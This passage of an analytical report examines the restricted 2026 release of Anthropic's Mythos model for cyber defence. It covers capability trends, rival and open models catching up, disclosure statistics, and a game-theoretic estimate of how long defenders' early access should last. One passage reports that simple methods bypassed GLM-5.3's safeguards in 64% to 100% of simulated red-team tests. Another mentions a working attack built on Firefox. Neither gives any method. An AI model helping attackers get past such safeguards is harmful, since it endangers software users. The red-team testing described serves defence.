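Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated how early Mythos had arrived. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of building exploits, into one index and extended the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). On the earlier trend, the best model would have reached Mythos's level around November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to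 May 2027.

As with Cottier's estimate for GPT-3, evidence that Mythos was ahead of a trend would not show that it sped anyone up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fitted the trend after accounting for the time since the last comparable model and developers' renewed ability to make models larger. If he is right, a rival able to train an equally large model could soon have matched Mythos, whatever Anthropic disclosed.

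Whether Graham was right depends on what counts as similar. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the announcement and scored level with Mythos on some tests. Epoch AI found that this happened because some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, and because several older benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. On ExploitBench, a harder test, the version that partners received scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. The easy benchmarks also weaken the case that GPT-5.5-Cyber had matched Mythos by May.

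Open models were much further behind at first. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models in late June, scored only 21.4 on ExploitBench, although the security writer Uren (2026) argued on June 26, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had already closed the gap.

GLM-5.3 was a more serious candidate. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos "have now arrived". By that judgement, the first open match came when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, 129 days after the April announcement and a little earlier than Graham's range. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger of a rival's weak safeguards, but here it was also conceding that its own forecast had been slightly too long.

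Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, gives a different answer. It puts GLM-5.3's lag at 6 to 7 months. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 could therefore do the same kind of work as Mythos, but not as well. For an attacker who needs only one working exploit, being able to do the work at all may matter more than doing it as well as Mythos.

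Closed rivals had probably caught up in practice by October, at the early end of Graham's range. That month, The Next Web reported that security researchers had used OpenAI's and Google's models to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites.

The date also depended on what open developers wanted to release. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that no Chinese laboratory had previously given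 safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. A forecast that assumes every developer publishes all it can as soon as it can will give dates that are too early.

### Could older models have found the same flaws?

The restriction withheld less if people could already do the same work with other models, and whether they could is the main dispute in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. Epoch AI thought Mythos was clearly an advance in building exploits but was unsure whether it was an advance in finding flaws. In April, 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they disclosed 262% more. But Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

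The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it is unusually well checked. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws came more from raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws were serious.

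### What the firms with access disclosed

Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used Glasswing as a natural experiment in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Mosk collected 177,104 publicly disclosed software flaws from January 2024 to October 2026 and assigned each to the firms whose products it affected. The 13 treated firms, which had access, were the launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. Another 267 firms, all Chinese, did not have access because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025.

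Mosk compared the six months before April with the six months from April on, by difference-in-differences:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × (firm has access)

*N* is the number of flaws disclosed in a firm's products in one month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all firms alike. The proportional change due to access is roughly *e*^*β* − 1. Mosk estimated *β* at 0.784, which implies an increase of about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm per month. The 95% interval for *β*, from 0.38 to 1.19, implies an increase of 46% to 229%.

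The number of flaws with an above-median impact rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws were not trivial. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as those that a test can. Before the firms had access, the median time between registration and publication of their flaws was 75 days. Afterwards it was 22 days, so the firms were not clearing out old reports.

Software makers kept pace with repairs, at least for disclosed flaws. Using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers, Mosk ruled out a slowdown in repairs of more than about 13%. But Anthropic said its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so many flaws may still have been unfixed.

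### Were the firms comparable?

Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws per month, and the average Chinese firm disclosed 0.6. Five Chinese companies, mostly makers of routers and other devices, accounted for about two thirds of the Chinese total. Their record is a poor guide to how many flaws Microsoft would have disclosed without Mythos.

| Comparison | *β* | Change in disclosures |
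|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, to September 2026 | 0.784 | +119% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | | about +90% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for a separate change from February | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, pretending the launch was in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% |

The pretend launch had no effect, so the groups were not already diverging a year earlier. Adding Russian firms left the main estimate unchanged, but this is a weak test because the nine Russian firms had only ten flaws in total over the period.

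China's disclosure rules could also have distorted the comparison. Chinese companies must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk found that they instead rose from 157 to 193 a month. However, one independent registry recorded unusually few Chinese flaws from May to July, which may have exaggerated the gap in those months.

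Other AI tools are a bigger problem, because Chinese firms had no access to any of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February, the part linked to Mythos fell from about 120% to 63%. The 63% may be too low, because the partners were already using Mythos in March and Mosk attributed that month's change to the older model.

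The comparison with large non-Chinese firms avoids this problem because those firms could use the same public models as the Glasswing firms. It gives an increase of only 40%, with an ordinary 95% interval from a 5% fall to a doubling. A test designed for a small number of treated firms gives a *p*-value of 0.03, which is stronger evidence against chance. Mosk had to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. That left only two months to find a flaw, repair it and publish it, so the 40% probably misses some of the benefit.

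Most of the surge came after May. Flaws in Google's products went from 70 a month before the launch to 267 in April and May and 671 from June to September. Oracle's count rose from 28 to 67 and then 719, though it was not a launch partner. By summer Oracle may have had Mythos, and it could certainly have used Fable 5 or one of OpenAI's models. The six-month estimate therefore combines the partners' head start with a later period when American firms in general had much better tools than Chinese ones. The April and May figures are a better guide to the effect of early access alone.

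The comparison cancels out publicity that made every firm search harder, but not publicity that drew attention to the Glasswing firms or the free use of Mythos that Anthropic gave them. Disclosures at the average Glasswing firm rose by 86 a month, and Mosk's breakdown by finder suggests that the firms' own use of Mythos was not the only cause. The firm's own staff accounted for 28 of the 86, outsiders for 36 and unknown finders for 22. The outsiders did not have Mythos. Most of their increase came from people with no credited discovery in 2024, who may have been newcomers using public AI models.

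The firms' own discoveries rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is the best evidence that Mythos helped. But the rise reflects the combined effect of the model, free use and a public commitment to search. Giving some firms the same budget for an older model would have isolated the effect of Mythos.

### Outside researchers and attackers

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. Many earn bug bounties, which companies pay for valid reports. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products than researchers who had never worked on them. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' products, and they were no less likely to be active.

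The researchers seem to have moved to code where they didn't have to compete with Mythos. If so, some of the benefit spread to companies without access. But part of the decline may have begun in 2025, and the decline was small even for researchers who had worked mainly on Glasswing products, at about one flaw every two years.

Publishing more flaws could have helped attackers, because many users are slow to install patches. The share of Glasswing flaws that attackers used within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms, from 1.4% before the launch. The number of exploited flaws didn't change significantly, so the lower share doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Both before and after the launch, attackers used about 6.5 of the flaws that the 13 firms published each month within three months of publication.

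The share fell because the total grew. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers used 6.5 of them, or 1.7%. If the firms had published 760 and attackers had still used 6.5, the share would have halved even though no attacks were prevented. Mosk calls the decline suggestive, and the counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Many of the exploits that attackers used in those months also predated the launch, so a real benefit might take longer to appear.

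### Early access and withholding

Anthropic did two things in April. It gave Mythos to some defenders, and it withheld Mythos from everyone else.

| Policy on April 7 | Partners have | Other defenders have | Attackers have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps the model to itself | Older models | Older models | Older models |
| Project Glasswing | Mythos | Older models | Older models |
| General release | Mythos | Mythos | Mythos |

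Mosk's study is relevant to how Glasswing affected the partners, compared with Anthropic keeping the model to itself. The effect of withholding the model is the difference, for other defenders and attackers, between Glasswing and a general release. No natural experiment isolates that effect, because Anthropic withheld the model from all of them at once. The Chinese firms provide no evidence of this effect either, because Anthropic's terms would have kept them from using a hosted Mythos even after a general release.

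Ordinary customers outside the programme waited 63 days for Fable 5. Defenders outside the programme may have waited longer for full use of such a model, because Fable 5's safeguards could divert their requests.

Attackers who needed a model without effective safeguards waited until Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, between 129 and 163 days after April 7. Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards. The delay of four to five months applies only if GLM-5.3 was a good enough substitute for Mythos and Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos generally without safeguards. If the alternative was an April release with safeguards as strong as Fable 5's, withholding Mythos denied attackers much less.

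### How long should a head start last?

Landolt and colleagues used a three-player game to calculate the best length for a head start. A laboratory first chooses how long to give a defender exclusive access to its new model. The defender and an attacker then compete over the same software flaws in weekly rounds, and the attacker gets the model when the exclusive period ends. The attacker needs fewer steps than the defender, who has to find a flaw and then build, test and publish a repair that users take another nine weeks to install.

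Each step has a fixed chance of success per week, *κ*, which depends on the player's model. The average time to complete all the steps is the sum of 1 ÷ *κ* over them. With the rates that the researchers used for Mythos and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the average times for a single flaw are:

| Who has Mythos | Defender publishes a repair | Attacker is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
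| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Neither | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

The attacker is about three weeks ahead if both players get Mythos, but the defender is ahead by a week and a half if only the defender has it. This simple calculation assumes the window stays open throughout. In the full game, the gap between the two sides mattered more than how good their models were. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos made attacks more frequent but barely changed the defender's losses.

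The laboratory's payoff is the defender's result minus a penalty for each week of delay. For Mythos, the best window was 24 weeks (168 days) with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. A 168-day window would have run until September 22, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 after 63 days, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 after 129. The game has no rival developers, so the attacker stays one model behind until the laboratory decides otherwise. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work.

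The weekly rates are also guesses, because nobody has measured them. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts, such as a threat analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from published test results. The spread of these estimates probably understates the uncertainty, because all five came from one model reading the same documents. When the researchers varied the rates within that spread, some period of early access was best for Mythos in 95% of 150 trials.

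The length of the window depends heavily on the cost of delay, for which there was no public data. The researchers tried a range of costs and chose one for which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. They caution that the game supports early access as a strategy but does not give a precise duration. The 24 weeks should not be read as a recommendation for the next model.

### Lambert's second thoughts

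People disagreed from the start about how much harm a general release would have done. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said on April 10 that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". After critics called him too alarmist, he put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50/50, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

In early October, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and little seemed to have changed in the month or more since Z.ai released its weights. He expected such a leak to cause more security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump in risk.

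A rush of critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, including PHP, in what people called "Black October". On October 30, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to those who had described a new period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

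GLM-5.3's release was not a fair test of what Mythos would have done in April, because by September defenders had been repairing software with Mythos for five months. The restriction Lambert thought unnecessary may therefore partly explain the quiet he saw. But the repairs were far from complete. Mozilla had used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, yet Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on Firefox users. Lambert points out that a real attacker would have needed several more steps to do harm.

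Black October is also weak evidence against him. Researchers used closed models to find the PHP flaws, then reported the flaws. As of October 26, according to SC Media UK, attackers had succeeded only against decoy servers. To judge his claim about April, investigators would need to know which models attackers used in real break-ins and whether the Glasswing partners had already closed easier ways in.
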